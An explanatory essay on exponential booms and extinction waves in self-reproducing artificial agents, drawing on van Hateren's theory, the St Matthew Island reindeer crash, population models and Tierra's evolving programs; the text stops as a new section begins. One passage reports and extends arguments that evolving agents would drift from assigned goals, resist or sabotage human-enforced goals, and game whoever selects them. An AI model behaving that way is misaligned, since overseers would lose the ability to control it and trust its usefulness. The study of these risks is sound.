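# Population booms and extinctions in self-reproducing artificial agents

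## The argument and where it comes from

Self-reproducing artificial agents are programs or machines that bring about copies of themselves. The word *replicator* covers anything that does this, including animals. A manufacturer decides how many cars to build, but the number of replicators depends on how fast the existing ones reproduce. In animals this leads to booms, crashes and extinctions, which ecologists have long studied. It is less clear whether artificial populations would follow the same pattern.

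J. H. van Hateren, a researcher at the University of Groningen who had worked for decades on the vision of flies and primates, predicted that artificial agents able to reproduce and evolve on their own would occasionally multiply exponentially. In *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized in Artificial Agents* (2015), he also predicted that there would be waves of extinction and that the agents would waste resources and compete with organic life, including humans. These predictions take up only a few sentences of the paper, which is about how symbols could have meaning for a machine. His publication list, *Publications by Hans van Hateren*, includes the paper only as a preprint, with no journal, but the simulations behind it appeared in *Biological Cybernetics*.

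### Growth by doubling

If conditions stay the same, a reproducing population follows N(t) = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting population, t is the elapsed time, and r is the growth rate (births minus deaths per head per unit of time). The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or roughly 0.69 / r. With r = 0.1 per day, the population doubles about once a week.

Twenty doublings turn one agent into 1,048,576. At about one doubling a week, this takes about twenty weeks. After ten weeks there are only about a thousand agents, and half of the final million appear in the last week. An observer who judged the danger by the number of agents present would therefore underestimate it for most of that time.

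Whether a population grows depends on fitness, the expected rate at which a replicator produces offspring that can themselves reproduce. At the replacement level, births balance deaths and the population stays constant. The population grows exponentially if fitness is above this level, where the growth rate r is positive, and shrinks exponentially if fitness is below it, where r is negative.

This kind of growth can happen without evolution. Lewontin (1970), in *The units of selection*, gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, considers this perhaps the most commonly cited summary. A program that always copies itself perfectly reproduces without inherited variation, so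 its population can boom without evolving.

### Why a theory of meaning needs reproduction

The word "tree" refers to something for the forester who uses it, but in a computer it is a pattern that gets its meaning from the people who built or use the machine. Van Hateren wanted to know what it would take for a symbol to be about something for the machine itself. He argues that a living organism contains a process that estimates the organism's own fitness. The estimate is about real fitness because organisms whose estimates had no connection with their fitness were outcompeted. More specific symbols, such as one for "danger", get their meaning as components of this estimate. Without reproduction, there would be no fitness to estimate and no selection to keep the estimate accurate. Reproduction is also needed because the estimate works by controlling random change, which is mostly harmful and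 helps on average only if the rare successes can multiply fast.

The theory has two feedback loops. In the reproductive loop, agents produce offspring with small structural changes, and their true fitness determines how fast they reproduce. True fitness depends on an agent's structure and its surroundings, including other agents, so it changes from moment to moment. This loop contains no goal. The agents that remain are those whose ancestors reproduced at least as fast as they died.

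The goal-directed loop adds an agent's internal estimate of its own fitness. The lower the estimate, the more the agent's structure varies, roughly in proportion to 1/estimate. The estimate controls only the size of the changes, which have no preferred direction. *A theory of consciousness* (van Hateren, 2018) compares the process to diffusion, because organisms drift quickly away from forms with low fitness and stay longer near forms with high fitness. The variation can occur between generations, as mutation, or within one lifetime, as changes in behaviour. The loop deals only with changes whose effects the agent can't foresee from inherited or learned experience.

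The best biological support is that cells under stress, for instance from toxins or a lack of nutrients, raise their mutation rates. Van Hateren (2013), in *Active causation and the origin of meaning*, built a simulation around this idea. Each simulated organism has a hereditary type, which is a number on a line, and the environment is another number that wanders at random. Fitness f, counted here as offspring per lifetime, falls with the distance between the two numbers and with crowding:

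f = 3 · exp(−distance²/50) · exp(−N/K)

N is the total population, and K, set at 10,000, determines how strong the effect of crowding is. In these units, the replacement level is f = 1 and the growth rate per lifetime is f − 1. The typical size of a mutation is 3.6/(f + 0.1). The table shows what these formulas imply for both loops while fitness stays at a given value.

| Fitness (offspring per lifetime) | What happens to numbers | Typical size of a mutation |
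|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | halve every 1.4 lifetimes | 6.0 |
| 1.0 | stay constant | 3.3 |
| 1.7 | double about once per lifetime | 2.0 |
| 3.0 | double every 0.35 lifetimes | 1.2 |

At the maximum fitness of 3, and with unlimited room, one organism would have a million descendants after about seven lifetimes.

Van Hateren then ran 100 contests in which a population that adjusted its mutation rate competed for the same limited resources with one whose rate was fixed. The contests covered a range of fixed rates. The adjusting population did better every time and gradually drove the other towards extinction. This supports the claim that the goal-directed loop could evolve, at least under the assumptions of what he calls a toy model. The simulated organisms had an exact measure of their own fitness, which no real organism has, but introducing errors of around 10 per cent made little difference.

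### The conditions and the conclusion

Van Hateren names three problems that an engineer would have to solve before artificial agents could work in this way:

- The agents must reproduce autonomously, which includes gathering the necessary materials and energy for themselves.
- Their initial design must be open-ended enough to go on evolving indefinitely.
- They need a working internal estimate of their own fitness, one that can itself evolve and learn.

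He considers the rest of the theory, in which agents align their symbols by communicating, to be within reach of existing robotics. These three problems are the hard part, and the prediction is about what follows if someone solves them. Put in order, with premises from elsewhere in the paper filled in, the argument is:

1. Agents that reproduce multiply exponentially while their fitness is above the replacement level, and a lineage that remains below it eventually dies out.
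2. Resources are limited and the environment changes unpredictably, so agents' fitness rises and falls.
3. Artificial agents that meet the three conditions would reproduce and evolve in the same way.
4. Such agents will therefore occasionally grow exponentially in number, which he calls "a plague", and waves of extinction will occasionally occur too.
5. This wastes resources and brings the agents into competition with organic life, including humans.
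6. The agents' overall goal is fast reproduction. That goal is independent of human goals and so probably unaligned with them, and the same holds for the sub-goals that serve it.
7. There are therefore compelling reasons not to build such agents, even if it becomes feasible.

The boom in step 4 requires much less than the three conditions. Exponential growth requires only reproduction above the replacement level and enough resources to continue for a while. Open-ended evolution and an internal fitness estimate may help agents stay above that level when circumstances change, but an agent with neither could still cause a plague. Leaving out the fitness estimate would therefore not make a reproducing machine safe. The prediction of booms also does not depend on van Hateren's theory of meaning, which is far more speculative. The computer scientist Agoston Eiben had already given a similar warning,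 about runaway evolution in machines that reproduce, without relying on a theory of meaning.

Step 6 is different. It concerns what the agents' goals would be, and there the evolutionary part of the theory does real work.

### Why an assigned goal would drift

An obvious reply is to give the agents some other goal. Evolutionary roboticists already do something like this when they breed simulated or physical robots for a task such as moving quickly across a surface. The faster designs reproduce more because the experimenter decides what counts as fitness.

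Van Hateren argues that the arrangement stops working once the agents reproduce autonomously. If designers replace the internal fitness estimate with an estimate of speed, slow robots will vary a lot and fast ones little, as intended. But a fast robot still has to multiply, or its design will disappear, and in an autonomous population multiplying depends on true fitness, which may have little to do with speed. The assigned goal is also part of the agent's structure, so it changes as the agent evolves and learns. Variants whose goals happen to serve reproduction better leave more descendants. He concludes that the assigned goal turns "gradually, but inevitably" into the goal of reproduction.

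He expects this to go slowly in something like a bacterium or an insect and much faster in intelligent agents. He argues that high intelligence requires the ability to keep changing sub-goals and developing new, unpredictable ones, both within a lifetime and over generations. If so, more capable agents would be harder to hold to an assigned goal.

One of van Hateren's earlier simulations shows how an arbitrary goal might persist for a while. He gave one in four hereditary types a low mutation rate and the rest a high one, regardless of fitness. After ten lifetimes the population was concentrated in the low-rate types, because organisms mutated out of them more slowly. He argues that such a preference could not last in nature, because lineages that spend resources on an irrelevant property lose to lineages that do not. The simulation did not test this, since the rule linking types to mutation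 rates was fixed from outside and the organisms had no way to lose it.

Van Hateren also limits the word "inevitably" to cases where designers cannot isolate the goal from the rest of the agent's changing structure. He grants that isolation is "at least conceivable" in artificial agents but doubts that it could be sustained. In organisms the fitness estimate is presumably spread throughout the body, which makes isolation hopeless, but it is not obvious that the same applies to software, where exact copying is routine. If every descendant inherits exactly the same goal and cannot alter it, selection has no variation in goals to act on, so the drift claim is strongest for agents that rewrite themselves or copy themselves imperfectly. His other objection is that isolating the goal might prevent agents from aligning their symbols with one another. That is a problem for his project of giving machines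 meaning, but it matters much less to someone who only wants the machines to be safe.

The remaining option is for humans to decide which agents reproduce. In a footnote, van Hateren points to animal husbandry as proof that people can control reproduction and enforce their own goals on the animals they breed. He doubts this would work with agents intelligent enough for symbolic reasoning. Enforcement would presumably be unethical, and the agents would resist it and might sabotage the goals people set for them.

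Husbandry changes the argument more than its place in a footnote suggests. When a farmer chooses which animals breed, that choice becomes a large part of true fitness, so the animals drift towards whatever gets them chosen. With cattle, this is mostly what the farmer wanted. An agent clever enough to model the person choosing could get itself chosen without being useful, which may be a more immediate risk than open resistance. Either way, the outcome depends on whether humans keep control of reproduction, and van Hateren's conclusion about plagues rests on the assumption that they have lost it or given it up.

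### What the argument leaves open

The prediction is that booms and waves of extinction will happen "occasionally", but van Hateren does not say how often and gives no model for estimating it. The earlier simulations were meant to compare strategies for mutation, and he reports no frequency of booms or extinction waves from them. He does report that the population shrank severely when the mutation rate was badly chosen. When the rate was too low, new types appeared too slowly to follow sudden changes in the environment, and when it was too high, well-adapted types mutated away too quickly. How much a population shrinks therefore depends on how well its pace of variation matches the pace of change around it. Van Hateren set the pace of environmental change in the simulation himself, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a population of real machines would boom or collapse.

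A boom also need not end in a crash (a steep fall in numbers). Van Hateren agrees that growth ends. In the abstract of *Intrinsic estimates of fitness affect the causal structure of evolutionary change* (2015), he writes that environmental constraints prevent runaway reproduction, and in his paper on artificial agents, fitness also falls automatically as resources become limiting. Under his fitness formula, if a population is perfectly matched to an unchanging environment and there is no mutation, growth stops when 3 · exp(−N/K) = 1, at N ≈ 1.1K, or about 11,000 organisms. This is the carrying capacity, the population size that the available resources can sustain. A population that starts small approaches it ever more slowly and never exceeds it, because crowding lowers fitness immediately.

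A crash requires another cause, such as a food supply that recovers more slowly than its consumers breed or a sudden change in the environment. If the environment in the simulation jumps 10 units away from a population's type, fitness falls to 0.4 or less, and the population then halves within about 1.2 lifetimes unless mutants catch up. The step from limited resources to waves of extinction therefore requires either the changing environment in the second half of premise 2 or a delay that is not part of the argument.

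A population that levels off at its carrying capacity instead of crashing would continue to consume resources for as long as it stayed there. Its competition with humans could well last longer than it would in a boom that ends in a crash.

"Extinction" is the least clear term in the prediction, since it can mean the end of a single lineage, of the whole population of agents, or of other species. Van Hateren's text mostly supports the first reading. Earlier in the paper he says that a lineage whose fitness stays below the replacement level will eventually become extinct. Later he writes that nearly all variants die, but that reproduction "prevents complete extinction" because the few successful variants multiply quickly. On his account, the capacity for exponential growth protects the population even though most lineages die out.

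Lineages also die out when the population is stable. In the version of the simulation that follows individual lines of descent, van Hateren draws each organism's number of offspring from a Poisson distribution with the expected number as its mean. At the replacement level, where the population stays the same size on average, an organism has a chance of e^(−1), about 37 per cent, of leaving no offspring. Since single lineages die out all the time, a "wave" most naturally means a period in which many die out close together. A shift in the environment that lowers every organism's fitness at once would produce one.

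The text does not rule out the loss of the whole population, but gives no argument for it either. The main simulation could hardly have shown it, because it treats the number of organisms as a continuous quantity. A simulated population can fall to a thousandth of an organism and still recover, whereas a real one would be extinct. The protection that van Hateren expects from fast multiplication works only if some successful variant is still alive to multiply.

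The paper says that the agents would compete with organic life, but it does not claim that they would drive humans or any other species to extinction.

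## Why populations overshoot and crash: the reindeer of St Matthew Island

Limited resources stop a population from growing, but they do not by themselves make it crash. A classic example of a crash is the reindeer herd of St Matthew, an uninhabited island in the Bering Sea about 300 km from mainland Alaska. David Klein, a biologist at the University of Alaska, visited the island in 1957, 1963 and 1966. He described the herd's rise and fall in *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (1968). *FRIDAY, FEB 3, 2023* (Lee, 2023) reprints his paper.

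### From 29 reindeer to 6,000

In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 yearling reindeer on St Matthew Island, 24 females and 5 males, as reserve food for the crew of a radio station. The crew soon left the reindeer behind. The animals had no predators, and a thick mat of lichen, their main winter food, covered their winter range. The table gives Klein's findings.

| Year | Reindeer | Body weight | Lichen on the winter range |
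|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 | Not recorded | Probably 8–12 cm deep, as on ungrazed Hall Island nearby |
| 1957 | About 1,350 | Females 24–53% and males 46–61% heavier than in domestic herds | Badly depleted in the most heavily used areas |
| 1963 | 6,000 | Adult females 38% and adult males 43% lighter than in 1957 | Seldom more than 1 cm deep in those areas |
| 1966 | 42 | Females heavier than in 1963 | Little change since 1963 |

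The number for 1957 is an estimate. Miller, Barry and Calvert explain in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* that Klein counted 1,226 animals and added about 10 per cent for those he had missed.

Between 1944 and 1963 the herd grew 207-fold, an average of 32 per cent a year. The growth rate r was about 0.28 per year and the doubling time was two and a half years, so the herd filled the island in fewer than eight doublings. Evolution is not needed to explain the case. Nineteen years is only a few reindeer generations, and Klein attributes the change in body size to food.

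By 1963 the herd had overshot, meaning it had grown past the island's carrying capacity. Klein cites an estimate that winter range can safely support at most 16 to 18 reindeer per square mile, or 2,000 to 2,300 on an island this size. If the herd grew steadily between his first two visits, it passed that number in about 1959 and then grew to nearly three times that size. The true limit may have been lower, because bare rock covers up to half of the island.

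### Hunger or weather

Nobody saw the crash, but Klein dated it to the late winter of 1964 from the remains he found two years later. The marrow cavities were empty, which indicates that the animals had starved. Several females had died pregnant, and the size of the foetal bones suggests that they died in late February or March. Many of the animals probably died within a short time, because skeletons often lay in groups of ten or more.

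Klein blamed the crash on overgrazing and winter weather. Too many reindeer were competing for the remaining lichen, and they entered the winter in poor condition. Deep snow then covered the little food that was left. Klein had no weather records from St Matthew, but stations on two other Bering Sea islands had recorded exceptional snow and cold.

He later reconstructed that winter's weather with two climatologists, Martha Shulski and John Walsh. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer*, they found almost constant windstorms in February and March 1964 and a week of wind chills below −40 degrees. The article gives the season's snowfall on St Paul Island, 370 km to the south, as 140 inches (3.6 m), but Miller and colleagues give 2.6 m. Both figures are far above the 1971–2000 average of 1.45 m.

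Miller and colleagues go further and argue that the weather would have killed the herd even if the lichen had still been thick. They make three main points:

- Reproduction had not slowed much. Klein reported that the number of calves per 100 cows fell from 75 in 1957 to 60 in 1963, but he appears to have taken the earlier figure from the wrong sample. The correct figure is about 60 in both years.
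- A food shortage should produce a decline over several years. This herd was still growing by about 28 per cent a year and then lost 99 per cent of its animals in a single winter.
- Crashes also happen in herds that are not crowded. On Bathurst Island in the Canadian Arctic, 83 per cent of the caribou died in the winter of 1996–97, when there were only 0.03 per square kilometre. St Matthew had 18.

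These points show that a severe winter can cause a crash without overshoot, but not that it would have done so here. Klein notes that reindeer on St Paul survived the same winter well, although they had lost about 40 per cent of their number the winter before. Nunivak Island also had record snow, and had considerable losses but no mass die-off. The snow on St Matthew may have been worse or may have had a crust of ice, but the island had no weather station, so we can't tell. Miller and colleagues accept that the herd had used up much of its lichen and would eventually have declined anyway. The dispute is therefore about how suddenly and how far the numbers had to fall, and the weather probably explains much of both.

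The herd never recovered. Among the 42 survivors, Klein found no calves or yearlings and only one male, which was probably infertile. The herd died out because the few survivors could not breed, even though they now had enough food. Lee dates the last reindeer's death to 1982. The later section on critical population size covers this problem.

### Two herds that began alike

In 1911, officials released 25 reindeer on St Paul and 15 on St George, two of the Pribilof Islands. The biologist Victor Scheffer described what happened next in *The Rise and Fall of a Reindeer Herd* (1951). His figures also appear in Klein and Shulski's *The Role of Lichens, Reindeer, and Climate in Ecosystem Change* (2011) and Swanson and Barker's *Assessment of Alaska reindeer populations and range conditions*.

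The herds on St Paul and St George both multiplied about tenfold in their first ten years. *Land Mammals*, a page by NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, lists 250 reindeer on St Paul and 160 on St George in 1921. The St George herd peaked at 222 in 1922 and fell to 60 by 1926. The St Paul herd kept growing until 1938, when it had just over 2,000 reindeer, or about 19 per square kilometre. The St Matthew herd reached almost the same density in 1963.

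The St Paul herd declined over twelve years. According to Miller and colleagues, it shrank by less than 7 per cent in the first year and by 36 per cent in the second, and only eight animals remained in 1950. The lichen had almost disappeared, several winters were unusually cold, and in 1940–41 a glaze of ice covered the remaining food. Poaching added to the losses. St Paul's decline is closer than St Matthew's to what one would expect when a herd runs out of food, although Miller and colleagues suspect that bad weather drove its last three years as well.

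The lichen on St George stayed in good condition, so the herd there collapsed without having overshot its food supply. Swanson and Barker attribute the herd's disappearance to overhunting. Klein and Shulski say more cautiously that the reindeer lived near the village and the road, and that easier hunting probably contributed to the difference between the islands. Sources also disagree on when, or whether, the herd died out. Swanson and Barker give 1950 and NOAA gives 1953 at the latest, while Klein and Shulski write that a few animals survived until people brought in more in 1980.

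### Levelling off and overshooting

The standard model of growth with a limit is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the population, K is the carrying capacity and r is the growth rate when the population is very small. When N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As N rises, the bracket shrinks, reaching zero at N = K. Crowding slows growth without delay, as in van Hateren's fitness formula, so a population that starts below K never exceeds it, however large r is.

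William Ricker, a Canadian fisheries biologist, introduced a model in 1954 in which crowding takes effect with a delay:

N(t+1) = N(t) · exp[r(1 − N(t)/K)]

Here the population changes in steps, such as one breeding season to the next, and its size at the start of a step determines its growth over the whole step. With K = 1,000, r = 3 and a starting population of 10, the first multiplier is exp(3 × 0.99), or about 19.5, which gives 195 individuals. This is still far below the carrying capacity, so the next multiplier is 11.2 and the population reaches about 2,180, more than twice the carrying capacity. The exponent is now negative, so the multiplier drops to 0.029 and only 63 individuals remain.

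| Step | Logistic, r = 3 | Ricker, r = 3 | Ricker, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 169 | 195 | 16 |
| 2 | 803 | 2,180 | 27 |
| 3 | 988 | 63 | 44 |
| 4 | 999 | 1,050 | 70 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 910 | 112 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 1,190 | 175 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 670 | 264 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 1,810 | 381 |

With r = 0.5 the Ricker population rises smoothly, reaches about 980 after fifteen steps and never passes 1,000. In the 1970s the ecologist Robert May worked out how this behaviour changes as r increases. For r below 2 the population settles at K, though above r = 1 it swings above and below K first. At r = 2, where a sparse population multiplies 7.4-fold in one step, the population starts to alternate between a high and a low number. The cycle doubles in length to four steps at about r = 2.53 and keeps doubling after smaller and smaller increases in r. From about r = 2.69 the numbers are mostly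 chaotic, which means that they never repeat and that a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different sequence later. Regular cycles also occur in narrow ranges of r above that value.

In the Ricker model, a population can crash so far that it is effectively extinct. With r = 4 and K = 1,000, a population of 250 grows to about 5,000 in one step and falls to 0.0005 of an individual in the next.

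### Four causes of a crash

The reindeer show why delay has to be measured against growth. Their r of 0.28 per year is far too low for a crash in the Ricker model with yearly steps. A longer delay changes the result. In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson altered the logistic equation so that growth depends on how crowded the population was some time τ earlier:

dN/dt = rN(t)[1 − N(t − τ)/K]

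The population overshoots K when r × τ exceeds about 0.37, and it cycles permanently when r × τ exceeds about 1.57. At the reindeer's growth rate, these thresholds are delays of 1.3 and 5.7 years. A delay of several years is plausible for animals that can live on old lichen until it is nearly gone.

Old lichen is also a stock, and a stock that renews too slowly can cause a crash by itself. Klein and Shulski attribute the boom on St Paul to winter feeding on lichen that had accumulated while the island had no grazing animals. They say yearly growth could not replace what the reindeer ate and trampled. Suppose that an island's yearly growth of lichen feeds 1,000 reindeer, that the accumulated stock equals twenty years of growth, and that the herd grows by 32 per cent a year while food lasts. Once the herd passes 1,000, it uses up the stock in another 7.8 years. By then there are about 8,700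 reindeer, and yearly growth can feed only 1,000 of them.

Doubling the stock in this calculation delays the crash by only about two years and makes it worse, because the population reaches a higher peak of about 14,800. Real conditions are harsher, because overgrazing also reduces regrowth. Swanson and Barker report that after 22 years the lichen on St Matthew had recovered to only 10 per cent of that on Hall Island, so the herd had lowered the island's carrying capacity for decades.

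Enemies, which here include predators, parasites and human defenders, can bring down a population that has plenty to eat, as hunters probably did on St George. They often multiply or step up their efforts in response to a boom, which introduces another delay. Klein's *The Introduction, Increase, and Demise of Wolves on Coronation Island, Alaska* describes a case in which the predators crashed too. After two pairs of wolves were released in 1960, the pack grew to 13 within four years and deer numbers fell sharply. By 1968 one wolf was left, and the surviving deer lived only in rough terrain and dense cover.

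Enemies can also prevent a crash by keeping numbers below the point where food runs out. In his study of St Matthew, Klein suggests that booms and die-offs are common on islands because food is often the only check on newly arrived animals there. Where predators and competitors are also present, he expects populations to respond more gradually.

The last cause is selection for overuse. An animal that takes more than its share of a common resource gets all of the extra food, while the depletion harms the whole population. If the animals that take the most also leave the most offspring, overuse can spread even as it reduces the number of animals the resource can support. In the extreme case, called evolutionary suicide, selection favours traits that help individuals reproduce but drive the whole population extinct.

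Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer (2003) observed this in bacteria, in *Competitive Fates of Bacterial Social Parasites*. When cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starve, they gather into a mound where some become hardy spores and most of the others die. Certain mutants, called cheaters, form few spores on their own but more than their share in a mixed group. Fiegna and Velicer mixed different cheaters with normal bacteria and put them through repeated rounds of starvation and regrowth. Some cheaters became common and did little damage, and others died out while the normal bacteria survived. In other mixtures, the cheaters spread and the whole population then went extinct. Selection has also driven a population of language models extinct, as a later section describes.

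Selfish traits do not always destroy a population. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Evolutionary Suicide*, Mats Gyllenberg and Kalle Parvinen (2001) showed that in a broad class of models, they can do so only if the population disappears abruptly at some value of the trait. If the population instead shrank smoothly towards zero, the last individuals would hardly compete with one another, so taking more than the others would lose its advantage before the population died out.

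### What an artificial population could avoid

Whether artificial agents could prevent the waves of extinction that van Hateren expects depends on what causes them.

Delay looks the easiest to deal with. A reindeer can't estimate next winter's food supply, but a program could check how much computing power or money is left before it makes each copy. The information would have to arrive quickly, because programs can multiply quickly. If a population of programs doubles every hour and its information about a shared resource is a day old, r × τ is about 17, more than ten times the threshold for permanent cycles in Hutchinson's equation. A delay would have to last about 60 years to destabilise the reindeer population as much.

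Foresight could also prevent depletion if the agents limited their numbers to what the resource can continuously supply. Stored reserves would help them through a temporary shortage, such as a hard winter, but would only postpone the crash if the population kept growing. Unlike a reindeer, a program can be saved as a copy that needs almost no resources and can be restarted years later. Even a steep fall in the number of running programs therefore need not mean extinction, as long as someone or something keeps a copy and restarts it.

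Enemies are different because they respond to what the agents do. Agents might hide or become more varied, but defenders can change their methods too, and a larger population is harder to hide. Planning could reduce an artificial population's losses to enemies, but it couldn't eliminate them.

Selection for overuse is the hardest cause to avoid in agents that evolve. Foresight isn't enough, since an agent that correctly predicts a shortage may still gain by copying itself before the others do. Exact copying would prevent this selection by eliminating inherited differences, but the agents would then no longer evolve. Giving each lineage its own resources would also help, because a lineage that overused them would bear the loss itself. Where lineages share resources, those that lose restraint outgrow those that keep it, so evolution can remove restraint. The remedies for delay and depletion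 both depend on restraint, so in an evolving population they are unlikely to last unless something enforces them.

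## Tierra: evolving programs in a closed computer

Tierra is a computer system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, built it around 1990. He wanted to create life in a computer, and he defined life as anything that reproduces itself and can keep evolving in ways its designer did not plan. He described the results in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) and a working paper, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (1992). From the start, a routine in Tierra limited the population by killing programs when the memory filled up, whereas the reindeer on St Matthew Island had no predators to limit theirs.

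### How the programs reproduce and die

The programs need processor time and memory, which Ray compares to energy and space in nature. In most runs the memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions, which he had written by hand to test the system. This ancestor reproduces as follows:

1. It finds the markers at its own beginning and end and calculates its length from their positions.
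2. It reserves a free block of memory of that length.
3. It runs its copying routine, which copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
4. It gives up control of the block, and the copy starts running as an independent program.
5. It goes back to step 2 and makes another copy.

Ray measures time by the total number of instructions the programs have executed. The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one. Programs can read and run each other's code but cannot overwrite it.

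Tierra introduces errors at random. It usually changes one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that the programs copy, so about 3 to 8 per cent of the ancestor's offspring contain a copying error. It also changes bits elsewhere in memory and occasionally executes an instruction wrongly. Offspring inherit the changes, so the programs can evolve.

The killing routine, which Ray named the reaper, starts when the memory is about 80 per cent full. It keeps the programs in a queue, adds new ones at the bottom and kills whichever is at the top. A program generally moves up a place when it makes an error, so the reaper tends to remove the oldest and most faulty programs. Ray told the university's *Messenger* that "without the reaper, the creatures would live forever", and there would be no room for new ones.

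### From one program to a full memory

The first program and its descendants typically fill 80 per cent of the memory within 400,000 executed instructions. By then the population has doubled eight and a half times, to about 375 programs, not counting unfinished copies. Ray's laptop executed over 12 million instructions an hour, so this would have taken about two minutes.

The growth is exponential in generations but roughly linear in real time. All the programs share one real processor, so when their number doubles, each gets half as much time. Births therefore continue at about one per thousand executed instructions, however many programs there are. A population can grow exponentially in real time only if its energy supply increases with its numbers, as it did for the reindeer while there was plenty of lichen, but Tierra's energy supply is fixed.

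After the memory fills, most programs at first reproduce only once before they die. Births then balance deaths, and the memory stays about 80 per cent full for the rest of the run. The reaper responds to crowding immediately, so the population doesn't overshoot. Particular kinds of program later boom and crash, but the total memory in use hardly changes.

### Parasites and resistant hosts

Parasites typically appear within the first few million executed instructions. One kind can arise from a single changed bit, because the marker at the start of the ancestor's copying routine differs by one bit from the marker at the end of the program. If a mutation changes that bit, the program measures itself only up to the start of the copying routine. It calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and its offspring lack the copying routine.

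A program of this kind can't reproduce alone, but it can copy itself by running the copying routine of a nearby program, its host. It doesn't harm the host directly, though it competes with it for memory and processor time.

Ray found that this was the start of an arms race. The table lists the main types he described, with one example of each.

| Type | Length in instructions | How it reproduces |
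|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Uses its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Uses a host's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Uses its own routine and outcompetes the 45-instruction parasite |
| Second parasite | 51 | Can live off the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Uses its own routine and also makes parasites copy it |
| Social program | 61 | Can reproduce only beside similar programs |
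| Cheater | 27 | Takes processor time from social programs |

Ray tested resistance by placing one 45-instruction parasite between two resistant hosts. The parasite reproduced a little and then died out. In longer runs, hosts of the same length as these dominated for long periods while parasites kept appearing and failing to spread. Resistance could also break down. Of fifteen variants of the 51-instruction parasite that Ray tested against a resistant host, only one could persist alongside it.

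Hyper-parasites exploit parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaces the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's, so from then on the parasite spends its processor time copying the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of closely related programs. Social programs then evolved, followed by cheaters that exploited them. The whole arms race took about a billion executed instructions, or around 17 hours on the larger computers Ray used for long runs.

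### Why hosts and parasites rise and fall

To study the relationship between hosts and parasites, Ray turned mutation off and ran the ancestor with the 45-instruction parasite under conditions that favour short programs. The ancestor executes ten instructions for each one it copies, and 839 in total to reproduce. The parasite is 35 instructions shorter, so it executes about 350 fewer. With equal processor time, it can reproduce about 1.7 times as fast.

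This advantage lasts only while hosts are common. A parasite can usually search for a copying routine only within 200 to 400 instructions of itself. As parasites replace hosts, more of them have no host within reach. Their attempts to copy themselves fail, and each failure moves them up the reaper's queue. Once many parasites have died, the hosts have room to multiply again, and the parasites can start another boom. In Ray's experiment, hosts and parasites coexisted indefinitely.

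Ray compares this to the cycles produced by the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of predators and prey:

dH/dt = aH − bHP

dP/dt = cHP − mP

H is the number of hosts, P is the number of parasites, a is the hosts' growth rate without parasites, and m is the parasites' death rate. The constant b measures how much parasites harm hosts, and c measures how much hosts help parasites. Parasites increase while H is above m/c, and hosts increase while P is below a/b. Parasites are at their peak when the number of hosts has fallen to m/c, so the hosts keep declining until the number of parasites drops below a/b.

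These equations don't quite fit Tierra, because its hosts and parasites share a nearly constant amount of memory, so when one group gains space, the other loses it. If both responded immediately to the current mixture, the mixture would settle down instead of cycling, so there is probably a delay. Ray does not identify one, but his design suggests two possibilities. A failing parasite has to move up the queue before it dies, and it may be able to keep using a dead host's copying routine, since the reaper does not erase dead code. Ray also saw stable cycles between hosts 79 and 80 instructions long with no parasites present, so parasites can't be the only cause of cycling in Tierra.

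The 1992 paper shows that host and parasite populations boom and decline in cycles, but it gives no population counts, so it doesn't show how close either population came to extinction.

### How lineages and whole populations died out

Competition could eliminate a lineage even when no parasites were present. With mutation turned off, hosts 79 instructions long drove hosts 93 instructions long extinct after about 6 million executed instructions. Hosts 89 instructions long lasted less than a million executed instructions, because they needed about 40 per cent more processor time than normal to reproduce.

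Parasites can make one lineage crash, but they sometimes protected others from extinction. Ray put hosts of twenty different lengths together, and after 30 million executed instructions only the eight shortest remained. When he added one type of parasite and repeated the experiment, fifteen of the twenty host types survived, along with the parasite. He compares the parasite to a keystone species, such as a predator that stops the strongest competitor from crowding out the others.

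The closest thing to an extinction wave came in long runs where neither short nor long programs had a built-in advantage. Programs with lengths in the eighties dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Within another 1 or 2 million executed instructions, programs about 400 to 800 instructions long took over. Ray reports which lengths dominated but not how many lineages died out in the takeover, so it may not have been a true extinction wave. The physical environment stayed the same throughout, so a sudden upheaval does not require a change in it. Much of each program's environment consisted of other, evolving programs.

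Ray reports that two whole communities also died out after long runs. Shortly before, their dominant programs had grown from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. In one community, only a few programs could still reproduce, and their offspring were sterile.

Ray's explanation is that the programs had become too long for the mutation rate. At his usual settings, counting only copying errors, about 92 to 97 per cent of the offspring of an 80-instruction program are exact copies. For a program of 1,400 instructions, the share is between 25 and 57 per cent. Natural selection can't preserve a working design if errors damage it faster than the intact copies multiply.

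Ray's later experiments support this explanation. He ran Tierra at eight mutation rates. At the two highest, where mutations hit every program or every second program in each generation, the community often died out. Evolution was fastest at the next rate down, one mutation per four generations, and there the community survived. That rate was only half of one that could destroy the population.

Van Hateren's simulation could not provide this evidence, because its population could recover from a fraction of an organism. The evidence also raises a problem for his design, in which agents vary more when they estimate their fitness to be low. If fitness is low because there are already too many harmful changes, more variation could make the decline worse.

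### Efficient programs and wasteful ones

Van Hateren expects evolving agents to waste resources. In Tierra, that depended on how Ray allocated processor time.

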